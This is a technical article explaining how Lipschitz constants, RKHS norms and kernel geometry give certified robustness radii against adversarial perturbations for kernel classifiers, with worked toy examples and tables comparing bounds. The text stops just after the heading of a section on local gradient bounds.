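# Lipschitz bounds and certified margins for kernel classifiers

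## What is a kernel classifier, and what does it mean to certify a prediction?

A kernel classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes by comparing each new input with its training examples, each of which has a weight. To score an input, the model multiplies the input's similarity to each example by that example's weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the class with the highest score. Support vector machines are the best-known kernel classifiers. Certifying a prediction means proving that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the predicted class.

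Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier err. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the subject to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues showed that an adversary could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers misclassified images after changes too small to see, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise of the same size seldom causes such errors, so testing on noisy inputs reveals little about the worst case. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas defences supported only by experiments have a poor record. Researchers would show that a defence withstood the known attacks, and then somebody would tune a better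 attack.

### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, y) that takes two inputs and returns a number, which can be read as their similarity. It must also be positive definite: for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum Σ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. k satisfies this condition if and only if there is a map Φ, called the feature map, that sends inputs to vectors such that k(x, y) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y) (Fiedler 2023, *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). For the kernel xy + x²y² on the real line, Φ(x) is the pair (x, x²), and a score that is linear in those two features is a parabola in x.

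Most of the work on certificates concerns the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the bandwidth σ sets. No finite list of features reproduces it. Its feature map sends x to a whole function, k(x, ·), a bell-shaped bump centred on x. Sums of such bumps with arbitrary weights, together with their limits, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of the kernel. The inner product in this space follows from one rule: the inner product of the bumps at x and y is k(x, y). From the rule comes the reproducing property, that the value f(x) of any function f in the space is the inner product of f with k(x, ·). The length of f in the space is its RKHS norm, ‖f‖, and for a weighted sum f = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, ·) its square is

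‖f‖² = Σ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The kernel distance between two inputs is the RKHS distance between their feature vectors, √(k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)).

An example with two training points on a line shows all of this at work. Put a positive example at 0 and a negative one at 2, take σ = 1, and give them the weights +1 and −1. The score is f(x) = exp(−x²/2) − exp(−(x − 2)²/2), and the model predicts the positive class wherever f is above zero, which is everywhere to the left of x = 1. The similarity of the two training points is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. By the reproducing property f(0) = k(0, 0) − k(2, 0) = 1 − 0.135 = 0.865. The squared norm is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.729, so ‖f‖ ≈ 1.315. (This is also the kernel distance between the two training points, since f is the difference of their feature vectors.)

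Suppose the negative example moves from 2 to 0.2, but the scores at the two points must stay at 0.865 and −0.865. The bumps now overlap almost entirely and nearly cancel, so the weights have to grow to about ±43.7, and the norm rises to about 8.7. A function that changes quickly between nearby inputs has a large norm, which is why Fiedler describes the RKHS norm as a measure of complexity or smoothness relative to the kernel.

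### Where the weights come from

The RKHS of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, but training only requires finding one weight per training point and class. This follows from the representer theorem. If an objective consists of a loss that depends on f only through its values at the training points, plus a penalty that grows with ‖f‖, then every minimiser has the form f = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, ·). To prove this, we can write any f as a weighted sum of the functions k(xᵢ, ·) plus a part orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the orthogonal part is zero at every training point, so a minimiser can't include it, because it would increase the norm without changing the loss.

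Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, train their models with the three usual losses. With labels y = ±1:

- The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which vanishes once an input has a score of at least 1 on the correct side.
- Kernel ridge regression uses the squared error, (y − f(x))². Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe it as a search for a smooth RKHS function with a small mean squared error, where a regularisation constant λ determines the smoothness.
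- Kernel logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which shrinks as the score grows but never reaches zero.

Ridge regression is the easiest to solve, because its weights satisfy the linear equation (K + λI)α = y, where K is the table of similarities between training points. The toy classifier above is the ridge solution for λ = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. For more than two classes, the model has one score function fⱼ per class, each with its own weights. The three losses lead to different weights, but every trained score is a weighted sum of similarities, so the same certificates apply.

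### Certificates from below, attacks from above

Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a perturbation δ. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every pixel to change at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas an ℓ2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels or slight changes to many.

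For an input x with predicted class c, the score margin is f_c(x) minus the highest score of any other class; in the binary case it is |f(x)|. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, state the central problem as finding the smallest δ for which some other class scores at least as high as c at x + δ, with x + δ still a valid input (pixels between 0 and 1, for an image). For most classifiers this minimisation is non-convex and researchers cannot solve it exactly, so they bound the size of the smallest δ from above and below.

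An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the predicted class. The size of any such perturbation, called the attack distance, is an upper bound on the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation. Yadav and colleagues find the attack distance by bisection, running the attack under a size limit, lowering the limit after a success, raising it after a failure, and repeating. A certificate is a proof that every perturbation below some size, called the certified radius, leaves the class unchanged. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the size of that smallest perturbation.

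The true distance lies somewhere between the two. A small certified radius may mean that the decision boundary is close or only that the proof was crude, and the radius alone is not enough to tell which. For this reason, Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A model may be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though the certified radius may be tiny.

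### The linear classifier, where the two bounds meet

Suppose each score is a plain weighted sum of the input's coordinates, fⱼ(x) = ⟨wⱼ, x⟩. A perturbation δ changes the lead of class c over class j by ⟨w_c − wⱼ, δ⟩. How large can this change be for a δ of given size? Hölder's inequality gives the answer, |⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for every w some δ attains equality. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. To erase the lead a perturbation must have size at least

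⟨w_c − wⱼ, x⟩ / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖_q,

and the smallest of these values over all rivals j is the exact distance to the decision boundary, as Hein and Andriushchenko point out.

In a binary example with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the score w·x is 10. For ℓ2 perturbations, the dual norm of w is 5, so the certified radius is 10/5 = 2. No larger radius can be certified, because the perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) has length 2 and brings the score to exactly zero. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the radius is 10/7 ≈ 1.43. Lowering both coordinates by 10/7 brings the score to zero.

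### Curved scores and the Lipschitz constant

That calculation works because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. A Gaussian-kernel classifier's score may be almost flat at x but drop steeply a short distance away, so the slope at x alone doesn't limit how much the score can change nearby. A certificate needs a bound on the slope over the whole region that a perturbation might cross.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For a differentiable score and perturbations measured in the p-norm, it equals the largest dual norm of the gradient. The constant is global if the maximum is taken over the whole input space and local if it is taken over a ball around x. If the score of class c exceeds a rival's by a margin m, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant L, then no perturbation smaller than m/L can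 reduce that difference to zero. The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is therefore a certified radius, and almost every certificate for kernels builds on this rule.

We can calculate the Lipschitz constant L of the toy classifier by hand. Each bump is steepest one bandwidth from its centre, where its slope has magnitude exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. The point x = 1 is one bandwidth from both centres, and the two slopes add up there, so L ≈ 1.213. The decision boundary is also at x = 1, so we can compare the certified distance with the true distance to the boundary.

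| Input x | Score f(x) | Certified radius, f(x)/1.213 | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.111 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.865 | 0.713 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.460 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.121 | 0.0997 | 0.1 |

The inputs −2 and 0.9 have nearly the same certified radius, although −2 is thirty times farther from the boundary. At 0.9 the radius is almost equal to the distance to the boundary. At −2 it is only 1/27 of the distance, because the input is far from both training points, so its similarities to them, and therefore its score, are small. An attack that starts at −2 and follows the slope of the score downhill also fails, because it moves left, away from the boundary, into a region where the score shrinks towards zero without changing sign.

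The slope stays below about 0.41 within 0.33 of −2, so dividing the margin of 0.135 by this local bound gives a radius of about 0.33, three times the radius that the global constant gives. The proof holds only inside the ball where we have bounded the slope, so the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and the ball's radius. Hein and Andriushchenko, who claim to give the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, prefer local constants. They argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and that the transitions alone determine the global constant.

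Researchers summarize performance over a test set with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Correctness has to be checked separately because a certificate for a wrong prediction proves only that the prediction stays wrong. If all four inputs in the table belong to the positive class, certified accuracy at radius 0.2 is 50%, even though no perturbation of that size changes the prediction for three of the four.

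With several classes, the certified radius depends on which function's Lipschitz constant is used. The cross-Lipschitz constant, which is the constant of the difference between two class scores, goes directly into the rule. For a kernel classifier, the difference between the scores of classes c and j is a weighted sum of similarities, with weight α_cr − α_jr at each training point r. Many results for neural networks instead start from a constant L for the whole vector of scores, which gives an ℓ2 radius of m/(√2 L). *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku et al., 2018) proved this form early on. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the leading score falls while the rival's rises. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general factor as 2^(1 − 1/p), which is 2 for ℓ∞. The cross-Lipschitz constant never gives a smaller radius, and it gives a much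 larger one when two steep scores rise and fall together, because their difference is then nearly flat.

The certified radius depends on both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L. Doubling all the weights of a kernel classifier doubles every margin, but it also doubles L, so the certified radius does not change. In the toy case, a formula gives L, the steepest slope, directly. This is not possible for a model with thousands of training points in hundreds of dimensions, so an upper bound on L, such as one computed from the RKHS norm, takes its place. The radius remains valid, but it shrinks in proportion to how loose the bound is, so a bound twice as large as L halves the radius.

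### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

The Gaussian kernel depends on Euclidean distance, so ℓ2 is the most natural norm for its certificates, but many attacks on images limit the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm instead. A perturbation that changes each of d pixel values by t has ℓ2 length t√d, so an ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and √d is 28, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036, or about nine brightness steps out of 255. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels with three channels, d is 3,072 and the same ℓ2 radius becomes 0.018, or fewer than five steps. Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius r guarantees an ℓ2 radius r, because no single change can exceed the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation.

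The converted radius is again a lower bound, and how far it falls below the exact radius depends on the classifier. In the linear example with weights (3, 4), the ℓ2 radius of 2 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.41, while the exact ℓ∞ radius is 1.43. With weights (5, 0), the score at (2, 1) is still 10 and the ℓ2 radius is still 2, but the exact ℓ∞ radius is also 2, so the converted radius is 29% too small. For a linear classifier on 784-pixel images, the converted radius would be exact if all pixels had equal weight and 28 times too small if the classifier used only one pixel.

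## How do a function's norm and the kernel's smoothness limit how far a prediction can change?

The certified radius m/L needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L of the score, and for a kernel classifier a two-line argument supplies one. By the reproducing property, f(x) is the inner product of f with the feature vector k(x, ·), and f(y) is its inner product with k(y, ·). Subtracting gives

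f(x) − f(y) = ⟨f, k(x, ·) − k(y, ·)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the kernel distance, the length of k(x, ·) − k(y, ·). Fiedler regards the result as folklore and puts it this way: every function in an RKHS is Lipschitz with respect to the kernel distance, and its norm is a Lipschitz constant.

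Training determines the first factor, while the second depends only on the kernel and the two inputs. Since an attacker's budget is a distance between inputs, one more step is necessary. The largest ratio of kernel distance to ordinary distance is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, Lip(Φ), and therefore

Lip(f) ≤ ‖f‖ · Lip(Φ).

No constant smaller than Lip(Φ) works for every function in the space, because for any two inputs x and y, the function f = k(x, ·) − k(y, ·) satisfies f(x) − f(y) = ‖f‖² = ‖f‖ · d(x, y). A particular trained function may still be much flatter than the bound allows. The toy classifier with training points at 0 and 2 has norm 1.315, and Lip(Φ) is 1 for σ = 1, so the bound on its slope is 1.315. This is 8% larger than its true maximum slope of 1.213.

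Dividing the score margin m by this bound gives a certified radius of ρ/Lip(Φ), where ρ = m/‖f‖ is the normalised margin. Multiplying the kernel by 4 doubles Lip(Φ) but halves the norm of any given function, so the radius stays the same. Lip(Φ) alone therefore can't rank kernels, because the norm of the trained function also changes with the kernel.

### Computing the feature map's constant

For the Gaussian kernel the constant follows from the kernel distance. If t is the Euclidean distance between x and y, then

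d(x, y)² = 2 − 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

Because 1 − exp(−u) ≤ u, d(x, y)² is at most t²/σ², so d(x, y) ≤ t/σ. The ratio d/t approaches 1/σ as t approaches 0, so Lip(Φ) is exactly 1/σ.

Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, give a formula that covers many more kernels. Take an input x and a unit direction z, and consider k(x + sz, x + tz) as a function of the two numbers s and t. Differentiate it once in s and once in t, and set both to zero. The square root of the result is the speed at which the feature vector moves when the input moves in direction z, and the largest speed over all x and z is Lip(Φ). The reason is that the squared kernel distance between x and x + hz equals

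k(x + hz, x + hz) − 2k(x + hz, x) + k(x, x),

which is a second difference of k. Divided by h², it tends to the mixed second derivative.

The kernel xy + x²y² on the real line has the feature map (x, x²), so the formula is easy to check. The kernel's mixed derivative is 1 + 4xy, which becomes 1 + 4x² when y = x. The feature map's derivative is (1, 2x), and its length is √(1 + 4x²), the square root of that value, which matches the formula. The feature map's Lipschitz constant is √5 ≈ 2.24 on the interval from −1 to 1 and infinite on the whole line.

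Reverdi and colleagues prove the formula for integral kernels, which are averages of products φ(ω, x)φ(ω, y) over a random parameter ω. The proof requires an open, convex domain and differentiable random features φ(ω, ·) whose squared Lipschitz constants have a finite average over ω. Earlier bounds typically assumed one Lipschitz constant for all the random features, and they gave an upper limit instead of the exact value.

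| Kernel | Lip(Φ) for Euclidean distance | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, bandwidth σ | 1/σ | everywhere |
| Matérn, smoothness ν, length scale ℓ | √(ν/(ν − 1))/ℓ | everywhere if ν > 1; infinite if ν ≤ 1 |
| Laplace, exp(−‖x − y‖/ℓ) | infinite | only a square-root bound holds |
| Random ReLU network, weights of standard deviation γ | γ/√2 | everywhere, for symmetric biases |
| Polynomial, (⟨x, y⟩ + c)^p with c ≥ 0 | √(p(R² + c)^(p−2)(pR² + c)) | inputs within R of the origin; infinite on the whole space if p ≥ 2 |

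The Matérn kernels include the Laplace kernel at ν = 1/2 and approach the Gaussian as ν grows. At ν = 3/2 the kernel is (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ), where r is the distance between the inputs. Its second derivative at r = 0 is −3/ℓ², so the constant is √3/ℓ, which matches the table. The constant approaches the Gaussian value 1/ℓ as ν increases and grows without limit as ν falls towards 1, reaching 3.3/ℓ at ν = 1.1.

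The ReLU kernel comes from a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many random neurons. Each neuron computes ⟨w, x⟩ + b and replaces negative results with zero. A slight change in the input therefore affects only the neurons with positive results, which account for half of the average squared slope, so the Lipschitz constant is γ/√2. The usual layer-by-layer estimate for neural networks gives γ, which is larger by a factor of √2, so using the exact constant makes every certified radius 41% larger.

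For the polynomial kernel, the mixed derivative in direction z is

p(p − 1)(‖x‖² + c)^(p−2)⟨x, z⟩² + p(‖x‖² + c)^(p−1),

which is largest when x lies at the edge of the ball and z points along it. A quadratic kernel with c = 1 has a constant of √6 ≈ 2.4 on the unit ball. Images of 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1 can have length up to 28, and there the constant is about 56.

The formula of Reverdi and colleagues also works for norms other than the Euclidean one. If the perturbation is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, the worst direction changes all n coordinates equally, and the Gaussian constant becomes √n/σ. Converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ shrinks it by the same factor √n, so a direct ℓ∞ calculation gives no improvement here.

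Published Lipschitz constants aren't always the tightest. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) use the larger of 1/σ and 1 for the Gaussian kernel. With σ = 5, this gives 1 instead of 1/5, which makes the constant five times too large and the certified radius five times too small. They also warn, from a comparison on 100 random kernel classifiers, that the norm bound can be loose. Some of the looseness in the Gaussian case may come from their constant rather than the norm.

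### Why some kernels have no finite constant

All the kernels in the table except the ReLU and polynomial ones are shift-invariant: they depend only on the difference x − y. A classical theorem of Bochner says that any continuous kernel of this kind is an average of cosine waves,

k(x, y) = k(0, 0) · E[cos⟨w, x − y⟩],

over a random frequency vector w. The squared kernel distance between x and x + δ is then 2k(0, 0) · E[1 − cos⟨w, δ⟩]. Since 1 − cos u ≤ u²/2, it is at most k(0, 0) · E[⟨w, δ⟩²]. If the frequencies have a finite second moment, which means that E‖w‖² is finite, the feature map is Lipschitz, and its constant is the square root of k(0, 0) times the largest mean squared frequency in any direction. Others had proved that a finite second moment is sufficient. Reverdi and colleagues prove that it is also necessary, and that this value is the exact constant.

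The Gaussian kernel meets the condition of a finite second moment because its frequencies are normally distributed, with standard deviation 1/σ. Matérn kernels meet it only for ν > 1, because their frequencies follow a Student distribution with 2ν degrees of freedom, whose variance is finite only in that range. The Laplace kernel does not meet it, because its frequencies follow a Cauchy distribution, whose second moment is infinite. The difference is visible in the kernels' graphs, where the Gaussian has a rounded peak and the Laplace kernel has a sharp one.

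For the Laplace kernel d² = 2 − 2 exp(−t/ℓ), which is close to 2t/ℓ at short distances. Two inputs 0.01ℓ apart have a kernel distance of 0.14, and two inputs 0.0001ℓ apart have a kernel distance of 0.014. The ratio of d to t/ℓ has risen from 14 to 141, and it has no upper limit. What remains is a square-root bound,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2t/ℓ).

The square-root bound is an instance of Hölder continuity. A function is α-Hölder if its change is at most a constant times the distance raised to the power α; α = 1 is the Lipschitz case. Fiedler proves that if the kernel is α-Hölder in each argument with constant C, every function f in its RKHS is α/2-Hölder with constant √(2C) ‖f‖. The Laplace kernel is Lipschitz with C = 1/ℓ, so this result reproduces the square-root bound. A Lipschitz kernel doesn't guarantee that the functions in its RKHS are Lipschitz.

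A square-root bound still gives a certificate, because a perturbation must have length at least ℓρ²/2 to erase a normalised margin ρ. For ρ = 0.1 this is 0.005ℓ, compared with 0.1σ for the Gaussian kernel. Any single weighted sum of Laplace similarities is Lipschitz, because its slope can't exceed Σ|αᵢ|/ℓ. But the norm doesn't limit that slope, since large opposite weights on two nearby points can produce a very steep function of norm 1. The infinite Lipschitz constant therefore limits this method of proof, but it isn't by itself evidence that trained Laplace classifiers are easy to fool.

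Fiedler also states that the functions of an RKHS are Lipschitz with constants proportional to their norms if and only if k(x, y) = Σ fᵢ(x)fᵢ(y) for some functions fᵢ whose Lipschitz constants stay below a common limit. The "if" direction appears to be wrong. Its proof bounds a sum of absolute values by the square root of the sum of squares, but the true inequality is the reverse. A counterexample is the kernel min(x, y) on the interval from 0 to 1, which Reverdi and colleagues use to illustrate a feature map that isn't Lipschitz. This kernel is a sum of products of the functions √2 sin((n − ½)πx)/((n − ½)π), none of which has a slope above √2, yet the kernel distance between x and y is √|x − y|. It would be enough for the squared Lipschitz constants of the fᵢ to have a finite sum, but here every term adds 2.

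Large kernel machines often use the cosine representation to replace the kernel with an average over N sampled frequencies, which turns the classifier into a linear model with N features. Certifying such a model requires the Lipschitz constant of the sampled feature map. Reverdi and colleagues pose as an open question whether this constant converges to Lip(Φ) as N grows. For each N, they drew 3,000 random feature maps for a Gaussian, a Matérn and a ReLU kernel and estimated the constant of each map on inputs between −1 and 1. The 90% quantile of the constants approached the exact value as N grew. Because the inputs were one-dimensional, this is weak evidence for images, where a sampled map could be steep in any of hundreds of directions.

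### What is known about neural tangent kernels

When a neural network is wide enough, gradient descent barely changes its weights, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its initial output with respect to the weights. In the limit of infinite width, the inner product of these gradients is the neural tangent kernel. Under suitable assumptions, training with squared error leads to the function of smallest RKHS norm that fits the data, so a finite Lip(Φ) would give a certificate for the limiting network.

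Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that the kernel's feature map for the standard two-layer ReLU network has no finite Lipschitz constant, even among inputs of unit length, and that the RKHS contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large slopes. This happens because the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights contains a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 as a neuron switches on. If training adjusts only the second layer, the kernel is a rescaled version of the random ReLU kernel in the table, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

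Bietti and Mairal prove a weaker bound for the full kernel. If x has unit length and y is at distance t from it, the kernel distance between them is at most √t + 2t. A normalised margin of 0.1 then certifies a radius of about 0.007, compared with 0.1 for a kernel with Lipschitz constant 1. Bietti and Mairal add that finite-width networks lie outside the RKHS of the limiting kernel, so these networks may lack even this much smoothness.

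On the sphere, functions in the RKHS of a deep ReLU network's tangent kernel are Hölder with exponent 1/2 at every depth, although the constant may vary with depth. This follows from earlier proofs, which Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) build on in *Beyond ReLU*, that the tangent kernel has the same RKHS as the Laplace kernel. When two kernels generate the same functions, their norms agree up to a constant factor, and so do their kernel distances, so the Laplace kernel's exponent of 1/2 carries over. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) proves a bound for bounded domains that is far too pessimistic on the sphere. It shows that the tangent kernel of a ReLU network of depth L is Hölder with exponent 2^(−L), which Fiedler's rule would halve for the functions.

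Holzmüller and Schölpple extend the description to activation functions that are smooth everywhere except at zero. For networks with biases, the RKHS on the sphere is that of a Matérn kernel with ν = s − ½, where s is the order of the lowest-order derivative that jumps at zero. ReLU has s = 1, which gives the Laplace value ν = ½. CELU, a variant of ReLU with a continuous slope, has s = 2 and so ν = 3/2. This is above the threshold of 1, so the kernel's feature map is Lipschitz on the sphere, as it is for infinitely smooth activations such as GELU. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) argues for a similar description of the two-layer ReLU kernel on bounded domains instead of the sphere.

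A bound with an unknown constant factor can't give a numerical certificate, though such a factor is harmless in a theorem about function spaces. *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks* (2022) comes closer to a numerical bound for smooth activations. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network's gradients, which are the tangent kernel's features, and uses this to bound the Lipschitz constant of the kernel. But the bound depends on the random initial weights, and the paper treats its estimate for the infinite-width kernel as mainly qualitative.

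### Three certified radii for the Gaussian kernel

With the Gaussian kernel, every quantity has an explicit formula, and we can improve on ρ/Lip(Φ). Suppose a binary classifier predicts the sign of f, without a constant offset, and f(x) > 0 at an input x. If the prediction changes at another input, then by continuity f is zero somewhere on the segment between the two, so we only need to find how small the distance t between x and a point y with f(y) = 0 can be.

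The simplest radius combines the norm bound with the constant 1/σ. We have f(x) = f(x) − f(y) ≤ ‖f‖ t/σ, and dividing by ‖f‖ gives

t ≥ σρ.

This replaces the kernel distance by t/σ, which is accurate only for small t. Keeping the exact kernel distance gives ρ² ≤ 2 − 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²)), hence exp(−t²/(2σ²)) ≤ 1 − ρ²/2, and taking logarithms,

t ≥ σ√(−2 ln(1 − ρ²/2)).

Every Gaussian feature vector has length 1, because k(x, x) = 1, so ρ is at most 1 and this radius never exceeds σ√(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18σ. This limit is the same for every classifier, even one whose prediction never changes. For example, if f is the single Gaussian k(x, ·), then ρ = 1 and f is positive everywhere, so no perturbation changes the prediction.

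The loss comes from the geometry of the RKHS, where the classifier is linear and its decision boundary is the set of all vectors orthogonal to f. The feature vector of x is at distance ρ from this set, just as for the linear classifier on plain inputs. But the nearest point of the set has length √(1 − ρ²), and every input has a feature vector of length 1. Unless ρ = 0, no input maps to that nearest point, so a perturbation has to move the feature vector farther than ρ to reach the boundary.

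To use this, let u = f/‖f‖ and split the feature vector of x into a part along u and a part orthogonal to it:

k(x, ·) = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) v,

where v has length 1 and is orthogonal to u. The feature vector of y is orthogonal to u, because f(y) = 0. Its inner product with k(x, ·) is therefore √(1 − ρ²) times its inner product with v, which is at most 1. That inner product is also k(x, y), so exp(−t²/(2σ²)) ≤ √(1 − ρ²), and

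t ≥ σ√(−ln(1 − ρ²)).

ρ is the cosine of the angle between f and the feature vector of x, and the bound gives how far the feature vector must turn before it is at a right angle to f. The radius tends to infinity when ρ approaches 1, as it must for a single bump.

This is the largest radius that can be certified from the norm and the score alone. For any ρ between 0 and 1, let y be a point at distance σ√(−ln(1 − ρ²)) from x, so that κ = k(x, y) = √(1 − ρ²). Let f = k(x, ·) − κ k(y, ·). Then f(y) = κ − κ = 0. The score at x is 1 − κ² = ρ², and the squared norm is 1 − 2κ² + κ² = ρ², so the normalised margin is ρ²/ρ = ρ. The decision boundary is the hyperplane through y perpendicular to the line from x to y. Rescaling f produces any desired norm. Certifying a larger radius requires other information, such as the individual weights or the positions of the training points.

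The refinements increase the radius more when the normalised margin ρ is larger. At ρ = 0.9 the three radii are 0.90σ, 1.02σ and 1.29σ. At ρ = 0.5 they are 0.50σ, 0.52σ and 0.54σ. At ρ = 0.1 they agree to within 0.3%, so the choice among them hardly matters.

Support vector machines usually add a constant offset b and predict the sign of f(x) + b. The offset cancels in f(x) − f(y), so the first two formulas still hold with ρ = |f(x) + b|/‖f‖. If this ρ reaches √2, no perturbation can change the class, since two Gaussian feature vectors are always less than √2 apart. In the argument from angles, the boundary is now where f(y) = −b, so the angle between f and the feature vector of y is arccos(−b/‖f‖) instead of a right angle. If θ is the difference between this angle and arccos(f(x)/‖f‖), then k(x, y) ≤ cos θ, and the certified radius is σ√(−2 ln cos θ).

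### Two training points, moved apart

Let f = k(x₁, ·) − k(x₂, ·), with the two training points 2σ apart. This is the toy classifier for any bandwidth, with its decision boundary at distance σ from x₁. Its score of 0.865 at x₁ and its norm of 1.315 give ρ ≈ 0.658, and the three radii at x₁ are

- σρ ≈ 0.66σ,
- σ√(−2 ln(1 − 0.216)) ≈ 0.70σ,
- σ√(−ln(1 − 0.432)) ≈ 0.75σ.

Dividing the margin by the exact Lipschitz constant of f gave a radius of 0.71σ, which is smaller than the radius from the angle argument, even though finding the exact constant requires knowing the whole function. The Lipschitz radius is smaller because it is computed as if f had its steepest slope along the entire path, while the angle argument accounts for the kernel distance growing more and more slowly as the input moves away.

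If the two points are a distance s apart, their similarity is κ = exp(−s²/(2σ²)) and ρ² = (1 − κ)²/(2 − 2κ) = (1 − κ)/2. The true distance from x₁ to the boundary is s/2. All entries below are multiples of σ.

| Separation of the points | σρ | From the kernel distance | From the angle | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.455 | 0.468 | 0.5 |
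| 2 | 0.658 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.758 | 0.832 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.707 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 4 |

When the points are close, 1 − κ is nearly s²/(2σ²), so ρ is nearly s/(2σ) and the simplest radius, σρ, is nearly the true distance, s/2. The score between the points is then almost a straight line, so a bound based on the steepest slope is nearly exact. At a separation of 0.5σ, even σρ is within about 3% of the true distance.

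When the points are far apart, the radii stop growing while the true distance keeps increasing. At a separation of 8σ, the largest radius is about a fifth of the true distance. The bump at x₂ contributes almost nothing to the score at x₁, but it adds 1 to the squared norm, so ρ can't exceed 1/√2. The norm depends on the whole function, including parts that no small perturbation of x₁ could reach. A classifier with thousands of training points has thousands of such parts.

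### Several classes

With more than two classes, the predicted class c survives as long as its score exceeds that of every rival j. Each difference f_c − fⱼ is itself a function in the RKHS, so the binary argument applies to it unchanged. Compute

ρⱼ = (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖f_c − fⱼ‖

for every rival, take the smallest, and insert it into any of the three formulas. The class with the second-highest score need not be the one that determines the radius. A rival that trails by 0.5 with ‖f_c − fⱼ‖ = 1 has ρⱼ = 0.5. Another that trails by 0.6 with a norm of 3 has ρⱼ = 0.2, and it sets the limit.

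The norms cost little. The inner products of all pairs of class scores form a small table, with one row and one column per class, and they give every ‖f_c − fⱼ‖ through

‖f_c − fⱼ‖² = ‖f_c‖² + ‖fⱼ‖² − 2⟨f_c, fⱼ⟩.

The table has to be computed only once for a trained model. After that, certifying an input takes no more than its scores.

Omitting the inner product and using the sum ‖f_c‖ + ‖fⱼ‖ instead of the norm of the difference is also valid, but it can give a much looser bound. Suppose there are ten classes with one training point each, the similarities between different points are practically zero, and each class score has weight +1 on its own point and −1 on the other nine. Every class score then has norm √10 ≈ 3.16. In the difference between two scores, the weights on the eight points that belong to neither class cancel, leaving a norm of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The margin at a training point is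 2, so ρ is 0.71 using the norm of the difference and 0.32 using the sum of the norms.

A similar simplification occurs in training. Bietti, Mialon and Mairal (2018), in *On Regularization and Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, treat convolutional networks as members of an RKHS whose feature map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For several classes, they penalise the sum of the squared norms of the class scores. This limits every pairwise difference, since ‖f_c − fⱼ‖² is at most twice that sum. In the ten-class example, the sum is 100, so the bound on each difference's norm is 14.1, five times the true value. Penalising the sum still reduces all the norms together, but a certificate should use the norm of each difference.

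## How does a local gradient bound certify a Gaussian-kernel classifier?

Distant training points contribute fully to the RKHS norm. Hein and Andriushchenko bound the gradient inside a ball around the input directly from the weights and positions of the training points, without using the norm.

### The theorem and its proof

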